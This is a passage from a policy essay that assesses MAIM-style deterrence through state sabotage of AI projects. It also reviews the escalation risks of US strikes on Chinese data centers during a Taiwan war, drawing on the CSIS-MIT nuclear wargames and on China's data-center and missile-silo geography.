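The grid example is weak evidence, since rivals may have had no reason to black out the United States in peacetime. US policy on Taiwan is a better test of ambiguity. The uncertainty there is mostly about how Washington would respond, because an invasion would be unmistakable. With AI, it is also unclear what act would trigger a response. That ambiguity might still deter a cautious government, but it makes the fighting harder to contain after a strike, because a government that didn't know it had crossed a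 line will regard the attack as unprovoked.

Jason Ross Arnold describes how the United States could misjudge Chinese AI projects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project. It could also miss a dangerous one, because chips and buildings reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior US policymakers said they were surprised.

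A frightened government would worry more about missing a real breakthrough than about attacking a harmless project, because the attack might start a war but the missed breakthrough might mean permanent subjugation. Leaders could therefore decide to attack on thin evidence. Arnold adds that each side would know the other was reasoning this way, which would give both a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence and say the problem would exist without MAIM. They may be right, but their argument doesn't help a president decide whether to bomb a particular facility in China.

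Abecassis would move the trigger to something a rival could monitor much more reliably, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. But the first target might then be a site where nothing dangerous had happened yet, and its owner would find a claim of self-defense even harder to accept.

### How the target state would interpret the attack

Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently see training AI as normal and legitimate, and launching missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger. They say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

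Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. But even a justified strike could start a war. For the conflict to stay limited, the victim would have to accept, or at least understand, the attacker's view of events. An American public that believed in the danger might support a strike, but Beijing would show restraint only if Chinese leaders recognized their own AI project as the provocation.

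Physical attacks on AI projects might not stay limited. Delaney notes in the IAPS review that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear skeptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If the United States bombed a data center, leaders who saw it as part of an ordinary industrial program would look for another explanation, and during a Taiwan crisis the obvious one would be that the war had started.

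AI's mix of civilian and military uses makes it harder to keep attacks limited. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure contributes so much to economic and military power that the victim might see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended. Building data centers in remote areas would not solve this problem, because they can still serve military forces anywhere in the country.

Even if China recognized a strike as limited, more strikes might follow. Abecassis, in the MIRI paper, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an act fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to leave the actor worse off even if the act succeeds. Bombing a data center to stop a project is denial. He expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them, and he doubts that delay would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world or feared that its rival would. The attacker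 might then have to turn to punishment and threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, which he considers far more dangerous. In a war over Taiwan, such punishment would become the cost imposition that Heim and colleagues want to keep as a last resort.

Abecassis has some evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace, which he describes as a stable dynamic. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even kinetic strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is limited. The games offer mild support for the idea that covert sabotage can stay limited, but they also suggest that a government that used missiles would soon have to decide whether to stop or hit more targets.

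Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. By their account, then, keeping attacks limited depends on arrangements such as shared red lines and verification. The United States and China have no agreed escalation ladder for attacks on AI projects.

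### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can wait until it is attacked, because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive to destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state has to attack while the danger is still developing, and if it waits for proof it may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference, describing the nuclear arrangement as retaliation and MAIM as preemption. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use in response.

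Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could carry out a successful first strike. MAIM would instead make first strikes the means of enforcement. He also thinks it would encourage countries to move faster, because a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They say that because the attacker is not retaliating, it doesn't matter whether a retaliatory force would survive or whether anyone could identify the saboteur. This reasonably describes the sabotage, but the victim may still retaliate, and after a missile strike it would know who attacked it.

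A game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), includes a simple model of the nuclear case. Suppose that a first strike costs *I* to attempt. With probability *π* it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and the attacker suffers damage *D*. If a state that waits simply survives, with a payoff of zero, then attacking breaks even when

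$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

An attack makes sense only if the prize is worth more than *V\**. With invented values of 100 for *D* and 1 for *I*, the prize must be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10 percent chance. If the enemy can almost certainly retaliate, no realistic prize is large enough.

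The paper argues that an AI race has no such safeguard. A state that waits may be completely dominated by the winner or, if the winner loses control of its system, suffer the same disaster. This supports the claim behind MAIM that waiting is dangerous. However, the argument applies to a project that has succeeded. While the project is unfinished, its owner still has an ordinary nuclear deterrent, which a strike on a data center would normally leave fully intact.

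A similar calculation for a data center shows where the two camps disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the project would lead to disaster for the attacker, *s* the probability that a strike would prevent this, and *L* the loss if it happened. Let *q* be the probability that the strike would lead to nuclear war, with damage *D*. Leaving aside smaller costs, the strike is worthwhile if

$$p\,s\,L > q\,D.$$

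Leaders who think subjugation is as bad as nuclear war can ignore *L* and *D*. If they believe that *p* is 30 percent and *s* is 50 percent, they should accept any risk of nuclear war below 15 percent. For leaders who think subjugation is a tenth as bad, the acceptable risk falls to 1.5 percent. Arnold objects that nobody can estimate *p* reliably. Abecassis expects *s* to be low. Wildeford and Delaney question how large *L* is and worry about *q*. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and a government that accepted the MAIM paper's view of the stakes could use fairly ordinary guesses to convince itself that a very dangerous attack was justified.

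Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also argue that a state has little reason to give in to the threat, because it loses its AI program whether it gives in or carries on until its rival attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats against especially risky work, such as recursion, could push a rival toward safer methods even if it kept racing. This works best if the forbidden activity is narrow, because a country that complies can then keep its data centers and the rest of its AI industry. If the threat fails, the government that made it must either bomb a nuclear power or reveal that it was bluffing.

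### Proposals to remove the kinetic rung

More recent RAND work proposes ways to make attacks on AI projects pointless. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, while each disperses, conceals and defends its own facilities and keeps the ability to retaliate. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so no single moment would call for an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

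These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether data centers should remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protective measures that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists the recommendation that developers stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and sabotage a project without resorting to missiles.

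Resilience should reassure a state that fears an attack on its data centers. It is less reassuring to a state that fears its rival's progress, because that state can't slow the progress and may no longer be able to see it. To address this fear, Mazarr proposes that each side invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. This may be harder for China, which has less computing power.

Under an older proposal, strikes would enforce an international agreement. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a data center that violated it, even in a country that hadn't joined. Such a strike might have the support of many governments and enforce a rule announced in advance. But if China had not accepted the rule, it would have no more reason to tolerate the attack than under MAIM.

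In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Lonergan (2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about how AI will change deterrence.

Taiwan comes up only briefly in this literature. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to escalate into war. In the IAPS review, Delaney says that further attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already broken out. The same may be true of American attacks on Chinese data centers. If so, a war over Taiwan would make such attacks more likely, but not necessarily easier to contain.

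### Evidence and assumption

The physical claims, that large data centers are easy to hit and that remote siting would save lives, have the best support, but they don't show how the country attacked would respond. On that question, the case for MAIM relies on analogies, such as the one with Iran, and the case against it mostly on reasoning and a few tabletop games. In the Livermore workshop, which was not about AI, opponents tended to read limited American escalation as weakness. That is slight evidence against the hope that a rival would respond to restraint with restraint.

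The claim that agreed rungs on an escalation ladder would hold is untested, because nobody has agreed on any. It also depends on Chinese leaders seeing the same danger in AI that MAIM's proponents see. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to this danger as American ones, but the reports Mazarr describes suggest otherwise.

The critics make assumptions too. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data center would plausibly carry a serious risk of nuclear war, but none of them estimates that risk for a single conventional strike or shows that it would be greater than the risk of bombing a Chinese airfield.

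## What the wargames found about striking the mainland

Most of the evidence about how China might respond to American strikes on the mainland comes from wargames, in which people who know the subject play the commanders or governments on each side and umpires work out what happens. A tabletop exercise is a looser version, with more discussion and less calculation. Both can show which choices look attractive to informed people who think they are losing a war, but neither can predict what Chinese leaders would do.

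The wargames produced conflicting results on whether China would respond to strikes on the mainland with nuclear weapons. In the largest series that included nuclear weapons, no China team seriously considered using one in response to US strikes on ordinary military targets on the mainland, but in a smaller exercise, a China team did use one after such attacks. These games were about Taiwan, so any lesson about striking AI facilities is an inference.

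### The first games

CSIS varied the rules across the 24 games of its invasion study. Army Times (2022) reported, while the project was still running, that moderators let US forces strike the mainland in some games but not others. They also varied whether Japan fought from the start and whether the Philippines let US forces use its bases. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* says the strikes on the mainland came mainly from the air.

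The organizers left nuclear weapons out. Becca Wasser, who took part and runs the gaming lab at CNAS, said in *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’* (Insinna and Katz 2022) that this made sense because a game has to be narrow enough to manage. But the omission meant that neither side had to consider whether a conventional attack might lead to a nuclear one. The games could therefore show how much permission to strike the mainland helped the defenders, but not how dangerous such strikes would be.

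CNAS let its players use nuclear weapons, and the game behind its *Dangerous Straits* (2022) ended with China detonating one high in the atmosphere near Hawaii. Such an explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which disrupts electronics and communications over a wide area without blast damage on the ground.

In 2023 CNAS ran two more exercises, one set in 2027 and the other in 2030, when China would have a larger and more varied arsenal. Both China teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out of the war, but neither felt it had to use a nuclear weapon early. The attack on Guam in response to strikes on the mainland came in the 2030 exercise. With only one exercise for each arsenal, it is impossible to know whether the extra weapons led to the attack or whether another group of players would have held back.

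### The design of the nuclear games

Cancian and Heginbotham's study for CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested mainland strikes much more systematically. The US Department of Defense funded it. *Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian, 2024) gives the full account of the games, which Cancian organized with Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham.

They adapted the earlier invasion game to 2028, added nuclear weapons and ran it 15 times with a total of 85 participants. The players came from government, the armed forces, think tanks and universities. About a third were senior, including generals, admirals and former high officials. They formed American, Japanese and Chinese teams and played the military commanders in the region, not the heads of government. The American team also controlled Taiwan's forces, on the assumption that Taiwan would keep fighting.

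Each turn covered three and a half days of war. Umpires used probability tables to work out the results of missile attacks, submarine hunts and other engagements. At the end of a turn, either side could offer a ceasefire on one of four sets of terms: the Chinese troops on Taiwan would surrender, they would leave in stages and get their prisoners back, they would keep the ground they held as a Chinese enclave, or the United States would withdraw.

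The organizers set two conditions before each game. One was strike authority, meaning which targets on the mainland US forces could hit. The strictest rule allowed none. The middle rule allowed targets that were clearly non-nuclear, such as ports where troop ships were loading. The loosest rule allowed any target, including early-warning and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

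The other condition was China's nuclear posture. Some China teams had a force built to survive an attack and retaliate, with no low-yield weapons. Others had low-yield weapons, which for this game meant 30 kilotons, about twice the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Three levels of authority and two postures made six scenarios, and the organizers ran each two or three times.

Commanders in either country would need permission from their national leaders to use nuclear weapons. In the game, teams sent their requests to the organizers, who played those leaders. The organizers approved every request because they wanted to see as many examples of nuclear use as possible. The players did not know that approval was automatic.

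### How the China teams responded to strikes

US teams that were allowed to strike the mainland hit troop ships in port, air bases and command posts. According to Mark Cancian, the China teams always regarded strikes on clearly non-nuclear mainland targets as escalatory, but considered only conventional responses. They frequently cited the strikes to justify conventional attacks on Japan. When the rules barred US strikes on the mainland, some China teams in turn refrained from attacking Guam or Japan.

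That restraint resembles the tacit bargaining in the Korean War that Schelling described, where each side left the other a sanctuary. It also weakens Gunzinger's argument from reciprocity, which assumes that China will attack American bases regardless. If sparing the mainland sometimes protects those bases, striking it could lead China to attack aircraft and people it would otherwise have left alone.

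The China team did not respond with nuclear weapons even when US forces hit more sensitive targets. US forces sank Chinese nuclear-missile submarines in two games while hunting attack submarines, and destroyed nuclear warheads in another while attacking conventional rocket units. In two games they hit command posts that served both nuclear and conventional forces. Each time, the China team concluded that it could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. The organizers point out that these losses were modest and that larger ones might have had a different effect.

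Game 2 is the hardest to fit into this account. The US team, which could strike anything, deliberately attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. It struck the submarines and bombers it could reach, tried to disrupt nuclear command and hit leadership targets. The organizers say the China team reacted calmly because it could still destroy many American cities. But on the twelfth day of the invasion, the China team fired a nuclear weapon at the Taiwanese leadership's bunker in Taipei. It was the earliest such attack among the seven games in which China made the first destructive nuclear attack. The game ended in an all-out nuclear exchange.

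The organizers attribute that decision to the prospect of losing the invasion. Their explanation deserves weight because they watched the team discuss it, but a single game can't rule out that attacks on leaders and nuclear forces also influenced the team.

In two other games, China teams that had already used nuclear weapons reacted very differently to conventional strikes. In Game 12, China set off an electromagnetic pulse over the Pacific. The United States responded by firing hypersonic missiles at command posts, and China accepted a staged withdrawal from Taiwan. In Game 10, China destroyed an American carrier group with about 50 nuclear weapons. The United States struck early-warning systems with conventional weapons, and China issued a 24-hour ultimatum. When it got no answer, it launched a full nuclear attack on the United States.

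In Game 3, China attacked Alaska with conventional weapons, and the US team did not respond with nuclear weapons. Some Japan teams were keener than the Americans to strike the mainland before anyone had used nuclear weapons. After nuclear use, several threatened to deny the United States its bases in Japan unless it found a way to end the war.

### Gambling for resurrection

The China teams that used nuclear weapons destructively did so because they expected to lose on Taiwan. The organizers call this "gambling for resurrection", a term for taking a very risky step because the alternative already looks ruinous.

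In most games, China landed troops but then lost more and more of the ships supplying them. Between the third and fifth weeks, supplies fell below what the force needed, and without a working port or airfield on Taiwan it could no longer attack. The China team then had to accept bad terms, fight on toward defeat or use nuclear weapons. Specialists on China who took part disagreed about whether real leaders would use nuclear weapons. Some thought they would, to save the regime, while others thought the Communist Party was secure enough to survive a failed invasion and try again later.

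Twelve of the fifteen China teams reached this crisis. Seven made a destructive nuclear attack, usually on Taiwanese troops. The other five, including the team in Game 12, accepted a staged withdrawal. Mark Cancian and his co-authors therefore want the United States to prepare terms in advance that would let Chinese leaders back down without humiliation.

At least one nuclear weapon exploded in ten of the fifteen games. China used nuclear weapons first in nine of these and the United States in one. In two of the nine, China went no further than an electromagnetic pulse or a nuclear test. The report's lower totals exclude those two games, leaving seven destructive first uses by China, or eight including the American one.

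The American first use of nuclear weapons shows that a side can wrongly believe it is losing. US and Japanese forces typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, and two American teams wrongly concluded that they were losing the war. In Game 7 the team offered China an enclave. In Game 6 it attacked China's nuclear forces with more than a thousand warheads. The attack the team recommended would have killed at least 10 million people at once. The rules of Game 6 banned conventional strikes on the mainland. Nothing suggests that the ban caused the team's choice, but it did not prevent a nuclear attack on the mainland.

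Mainland strikes could still contribute to nuclear use indirectly. Ships are easier to hit in harbor than at sea, and sinking them there could hasten the invasion's defeat. A China team might then use nuclear weapons in response to the defeat rather than the strikes. In that case, the organizers' finding about motives would be correct, but it would understate how much the strikes had contributed to the danger.

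### How much fifteen games can show

Sorting the games by strike authority gives the following results. "First use" here means a destructive Chinese nuclear attack before any American one.

| US strike authority on the mainland | Games | Chinese first use | All-out nuclear exchange | Chinese withdrawal or return to prewar position | Chinese enclave on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
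| Clearly non-nuclear targets | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Any target | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

One game in the last row ended without a result.

China used nuclear weapons first in two of the five games without mainland strikes and in five of the ten where US teams were allowed to make them. The difference between 40 and 50 percent means nothing with so few games. All three nuclear holocausts happened in games where the United States could strike the mainland, but chance alone would produce that pattern about a quarter of the time if strike authority made no difference.

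The absence of any nuclear response to ordinary mainland strikes is also limited evidence that they would not provoke one. If such strikes provoked a nuclear attack in one war out of ten, a set of ten games would still include no such attack about 35 percent of the time. Some teams with permission to strike may also have made little use of it, so the effective number of tests may be smaller than ten.

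The organizers warn that the games don't measure the probability of nuclear use. Matthew Cancian (2025) repeats the warning in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* and notes that political leaders might prevent attacks that their commanders recommended. The games provide better evidence about motives, because the organizers could hear the teams explain their choices. Those explanations support the claim that players worried much more about losing Taiwan than about strikes on Chinese soil.

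Several China teams reached a crisis without any attack on the mainland. Of the five games under the strictest rule, the invasion was failing in four, and in the fifth the umpires thought the United States would have recovered without using nuclear weapons. This is evidence against AirSea Battle advocates' belief that Taiwan's defense would flounder without mainland strikes. The result depends on the game's assumptions, including how quickly submarines and missiles could sink the Chinese fleet.

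Mark Cancian and his co-authors nevertheless recommend that the United States not rule out conventional strikes on the mainland. They say ships and aircraft are vulnerable when stationary, and that even a few strikes would force China to keep forces at home for defense. They think the escalation risk is lower than CSIS's earlier study and other analysts had assumed, so US war plans should accept more of that risk.

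They also note that Chinese air defenses and attacks on American air bases would limit how often US forces could strike. The strikes might anger the Chinese public, prolong the war and make China less restrained toward American and allied territory. Like Meyers, they want plans and forces that work with or without mainland strikes. That advice seems sound even if 15 games can't establish how large the nuclear risk is.

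### Blockades and later exercises

CSIS's *Lights Out?* describes 26 games about a Chinese blockade, in which either side could start with much less violence than in an invasion. The games had one escalation ladder for China and another for the United States and Taiwan. According to the Republic of Agora's reproduction of the report (2025), US forces at the third level fight the Chinese military inside the exclusion zone around Taiwan. At the fourth and highest level, called "Wider War", they also attack Chinese forces outside the zone, including on the mainland.

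The organizers imposed these levels as conditions, so the levels reflect how American analysts rank a mainland strike, not how China would respond to one. The line between the third and fourth levels is the edge of the exclusion zone, not the Chinese shore, so an attack on a distant Chinese warship belongs to the same level as one on a mainland port. A data center hundreds of kilometers inland would be far beyond that line. There is no lower level for a single strike on the mainland with a separate purpose.

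CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) returned to nuclear escalation with two exercises about a long war. A 2024 exercise by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, began after China had used nuclear weapons and explored how the United States would react. An exercise that starts there provides more evidence about what happens after nuclear use than about whether mainland strikes would cause it.

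The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported on an exercise with 15 participants about a war in 2030. Heritage found strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, particularly on the American-led side, but concluded that the United States and China could keep a nuclear war from becoming a large-scale strategic exchange. It also warned of severe American shortages of precision conventional weapons and smaller nuclear weapons.

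The CSIS-MIT games had different results from the Heritage exercise. US teams ran out of their best long-range anti-ship missiles within days, but none considered replacing them with nuclear weapons, and no team asked for new types of nuclear weapon. Three of the 15 games escalated to all-out nuclear war. Heritage had argued for more tactical nuclear weapons before its exercise, which had 15 people play one scenario. That is weak evidence that leaders could control a nuclear war, given how the three CSIS-MIT games ended.

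All these findings depend on the scenario. War on the Rocks describes an August 2025 game in which 25 experts, more used to planning Taiwan's defense, planned for Beijing. The organizers came to suspect that scenarios with a massive landing and early strikes on American bases misrepresent Chinese thinking. They recommend more attention to ways of taking Taiwan that involve far less force and more political calculation. In such a limited confrontation, an American attack on the mainland would be a much larger escalation than in the CSIS-MIT games, where China was already invading Taiwan.

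### What carries over to an AI facility

In the CSIS-MIT games, American strikes on the Chinese mainland did not by themselves lead a China team to consider nuclear retaliation. This gives some reason to doubt that China would respond with nuclear weapons to a strike on a data center merely because the data center was on the mainland.

The wargames are much less helpful for judging how China would interpret a strike on a data center. The report describes American conventional attacks on ports, air bases, command posts, rocket units, submarines, bombers, early-warning systems and leadership targets, but none on a data center. A China team could see how each of those attacks related to the war, and then ask whether it was about to lose Taiwan or its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Losing a data center would usually have little immediate effect on either.

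That might make a nuclear response less likely than after an attack on troop ships. However, the players had no AI project to lose. The games show that expecting defeat can lead players to take extreme risks, but they can't show whether Chinese leaders who accepted MAIM's account of the stakes would see the loss of a data center as that kind of defeat.

A player acting as a commander trying to take Taiwan has little reason to care about an unfinished AI model, but one acting as a national leader, responsible for the economy and for China's position in ten years, might care a great deal. The game's emphasis on military usefulness was reasonable for studying an invasion, but it would probably make a strike on an AI facility seem less provocative than China's leaders would find it.

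Automatic approval of nuclear requests made nuclear explosions more frequent in the games, since real leaders might have refused some requests. This matters less for the finding about mainland strikes, which concerns what the China teams wanted to do, and no team asked for a nuclear attack in response to strikes on ordinary targets. The more serious gap is that political leaders might order an attack their commanders had not recommended, perhaps to show resolve or shock the enemy.

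How well the players represented Chinese thinking is also uncertain. Matthew Cancian writes that members of the American intelligence community played China. According to the full report, about a quarter of the China players were experts on the country, enough for half the teams to have one each. These experts tended to take China's no-first-use policy more seriously than the other players did. Americans may understand Chinese military options very well without sharing the anger or fear that Chinese leaders would feel after an attack on their own country.

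A planner would also have to decide how to classify the facility. A data center that trained commercial models might count as clearly non-nuclear under the game's middle rule, but one that helped direct missile forces would not. China may not accept the attacker's classification. In two of the games, US teams used nuclear weapons against military facilities in Chinese cities and justified this on military grounds, but the China teams treated the strikes as attacks on the population because they killed an enormous number of civilians. A conventional strike on a remote data center would kill far fewer people, but China would again judge the attack by its own view of what had been destroyed.

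The conventional reactions probably apply to strikes on AI facilities better than the nuclear ones do. China teams used mainland strikes to justify attacks on Japan, and some spared Guam or Japan when the mainland was off limits. Neither reaction depended much on what the Americans had hit. If China was not attacking American bases during a conflict, bombing a data center on the mainland could lead it to start.

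The four standard ceasefire offers in the games covered only the fighting over Taiwan, so none of them would settle a dispute about an AI project.

The tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes come closer to the subject, because their players sabotaged one another's AI projects. But those exercises are about competition over AI, while the CSIS-MIT games model the course of a war over Taiwan in detail. A useful test would give the China team both an invasion to conduct and an AI project it valued, with some players acting as national leaders. The organizers could then simulate a strike on an airfield in some games and on a data center in others, and compare the responses.

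## What a strike on a Chinese AI facility would look like from Beijing

If American missiles hit a port full of troop ships during an invasion of Taiwan, Chinese leaders would know why. The port is on the coast, its role in the war is obvious, and losing it would hurt the landing within days. Much the same is true of the airfields discussed in the debate over mainland strikes. A data center that trains AI models could be a thousand kilometers inland, in a region that also has nuclear missiles, and losing it might not affect the fighting. Chinese leaders would have to work out what the attack was for, perhaps while the missiles were still in the air.

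### Where the computing is

Through a program called "East Data, West Computing", China's government is trying to move data centers from the crowded east to western regions with plentiful energy. Fast fiber-optic lines connect these regions to customers elsewhere. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, the program also aims to bring growth to poorer provinces. It has eight national hubs containing ten data center clusters. Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* lists five western hubs: Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the Chengdu-Chongqing region. The three eastern hubs cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

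The eastern hubs are on or fairly near the coast, while the western ones are several hundred to more than a thousand kilometers inland. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats* puts the Ningxia hub more than 1,200 kilometers from the metropolis it is meant to serve. Some hubs, including Chengdu-Chongqing, are close to large cities, but Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes the clusters in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou as more remote. China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026), a state-media account, describes wind turbines on the Inner Mongolian prairie powering thousands of servers. China has therefore built some data centers in the sort of remote place that the MAIM proposal recommends, though it did so for energy and regional development.

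The official hubs are only a rough guide to where China's most advanced AI projects are. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* describes a 2021 government plan that assigned the four more remote hubs to computing that doesn't have to happen in real time. Training a large model fits that description, because it takes weeks or months and no customer is waiting for an answer. But MERICS found that technology firms preferred to process data near their customers in the big eastern cities, and that the data centers in the Ningxia hub were two-thirds idle in 2021. That idle capacity may have filled up since then, given how much AI computing has grown.

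China has also built nuclear missile silos in the interior. In 2021, researchers outside government, including a team at the Federation of American Scientists, revealed three new fields with room for up to 320 intercontinental missiles. Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* places the fields in the northwest, and *Nuclear Arsenal of China* lists one each in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Gansu and Inner Mongolia each have both a computing hub and a silo field, and Ningxia lies between them. The two southwestern hubs, Guizhou and Chengdu-Chongqing, are in regions without a new field. That is only partly reassuring, because China has other nuclear missiles, including an older liquid-fuel type. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Pentagon expects about 50 modernized silos for that type.

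The danger of striking a data center in one of these regions is that Chinese officers might think the missile was headed for a silo field while it was still in flight. The missile wouldn't hit a silo by accident, because the two sites can be hundreds of kilometers apart.

### What Chinese officers would see first

A missile heading for a data center in northwestern China has to cross a great deal of Chinese territory, while one fired at a coastal port crosses little or none. For much of the flight, the data center missile's course might also be consistent with an attack on a silo field. Radar can show an incoming missile and roughly where it is going, but not whether the warhead is nuclear or which building is the target.

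China may be reducing the time its officers have to determine whether an incoming missile is nuclear. Breaking Defense (2025) reports the Pentagon's assessment that China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles, very likely to support an early-warning counterstrike, in which China would launch its missiles before the incoming ones landed. Chinese leaders would then have to decide without seeing the impact, which could have shown them that a conventional warhead had destroyed a data center.

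However, a silo with a missile in it doesn't necessarily contain a nuclear warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think it stores nearly all of them separately from their launchers. They can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and they count these warheads as made for missiles that China is still fielding. If most warheads are in storage, China couldn't launch most of its arsenal within minutes of a false alarm. Kristensen and colleagues add that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal circumstances. He might do so in a war with the United States, so this safeguard could be weakest when an American strike was most likely.

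Beijing might worry as much about the aircraft used in a strike as about the missiles. *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2024) describes seventeen ways in which a Taiwan war might lead China to use nuclear weapons first. It is the fourth volume of the RAND study that includes *Denial Without Disaster*. Several of the seventeen involve American bombers. The United States has used the B-52 for nuclear signaling and for conventional attacks, as in Iraq in 2003. Its new B-21 can also carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, so an enemy that detects one can't tell which kind is on board.

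Geist and colleagues also warn that if Washington risked aircraft that are expensive, scarce and able to carry nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders might conclude that it wanted far more than to stop an invasion. A strike on a data center could make this conclusion more tempting than a strike on an airfield, which would have an obvious military purpose. Chinese officers might struggle to explain why the United States was using some of its best weapons on a building that had nothing to do with the battle.

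Near the capital, the more likely mistake would be to read a strike as an attempt to kill China's leaders. According to Geist and colleagues, Chinese military writers have concluded from recent American wars that the United States tries to kill enemy leaders at the outset. In their scenario, American bombers attack a munitions factory near Beijing, first destroying some of the city's air defenses so they can reach it safely. Chinese leaders see their defenses failing and bombers approaching, and they might fire nuclear weapons before they learn that the factory was the target. The scenario would be the same if the bombers were heading for a data center in the Beijing hub.

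Air defenses are a problem in the interior too. Asia Times describes a vast defensive network at the silo field in Xinjiang, and Geist and colleagues note that China already has radar sites near some of its silos. To clear a safe route to a data center, American commanders might attack radars that also help warn of a nuclear strike.

A nuclear misreading is still not the most likely outcome, because China would have to believe that the United States was starting a nuclear war, or trying to destroy China's nuclear forces, with very few weapons. Disarming China would require striking hundreds of targets, so a handful of missiles heading inland would make little sense as the whole attack, though they could look like the first part of one.

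### Entanglement and its skeptics

Analysts use "entanglement" for links between nuclear and conventional forces that could turn a conventional attack into a nuclear crisis. Geist and colleagues take their three categories of entanglement from the political scientist David Logan. Technological entanglement means that nuclear and conventional weapons use delivery systems that are identical or that an enemy can't tell apart. Geographic entanglement means that a country puts both kinds of forces in the same area. Operational entanglement means that both depend on the same institutions or practices, such as a shared command network.

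The DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam, is China's clearest case of a weapon with both conventional and nuclear roles. Its crews can replace a conventional warhead with a nuclear one in the field, and one brigade practiced doing so in 2017. Kristensen and colleagues say the DF-26 appears to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role. If the United States attacked DF-26 launchers to protect its air bases, it could therefore destroy part of China's nuclear force.

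Operational entanglement is the more plausible concern with a data center. Chinese forces might process warning data at an AI facility, or run both nuclear and conventional communications through it. It is not publicly known whether they do this anywhere, and American planners might not know either. Geographic entanglement would matter if the data center were next to a missile base, but not if it were only in the same province as a silo field. Technological entanglement is not the concern, because a data center doesn't launch anything.

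James Acton, whose work Geist and colleagues summarize, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that is meant to influence the conventional war but unintentionally damages the enemy's nuclear capability, because the target serves both conventional and nuclear forces. He points out that the command and communications systems involved may be far from the fighting. The victim might misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear one. It might also fear that it was losing its last chance to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, or that it had to use its nuclear weapons before losing them.

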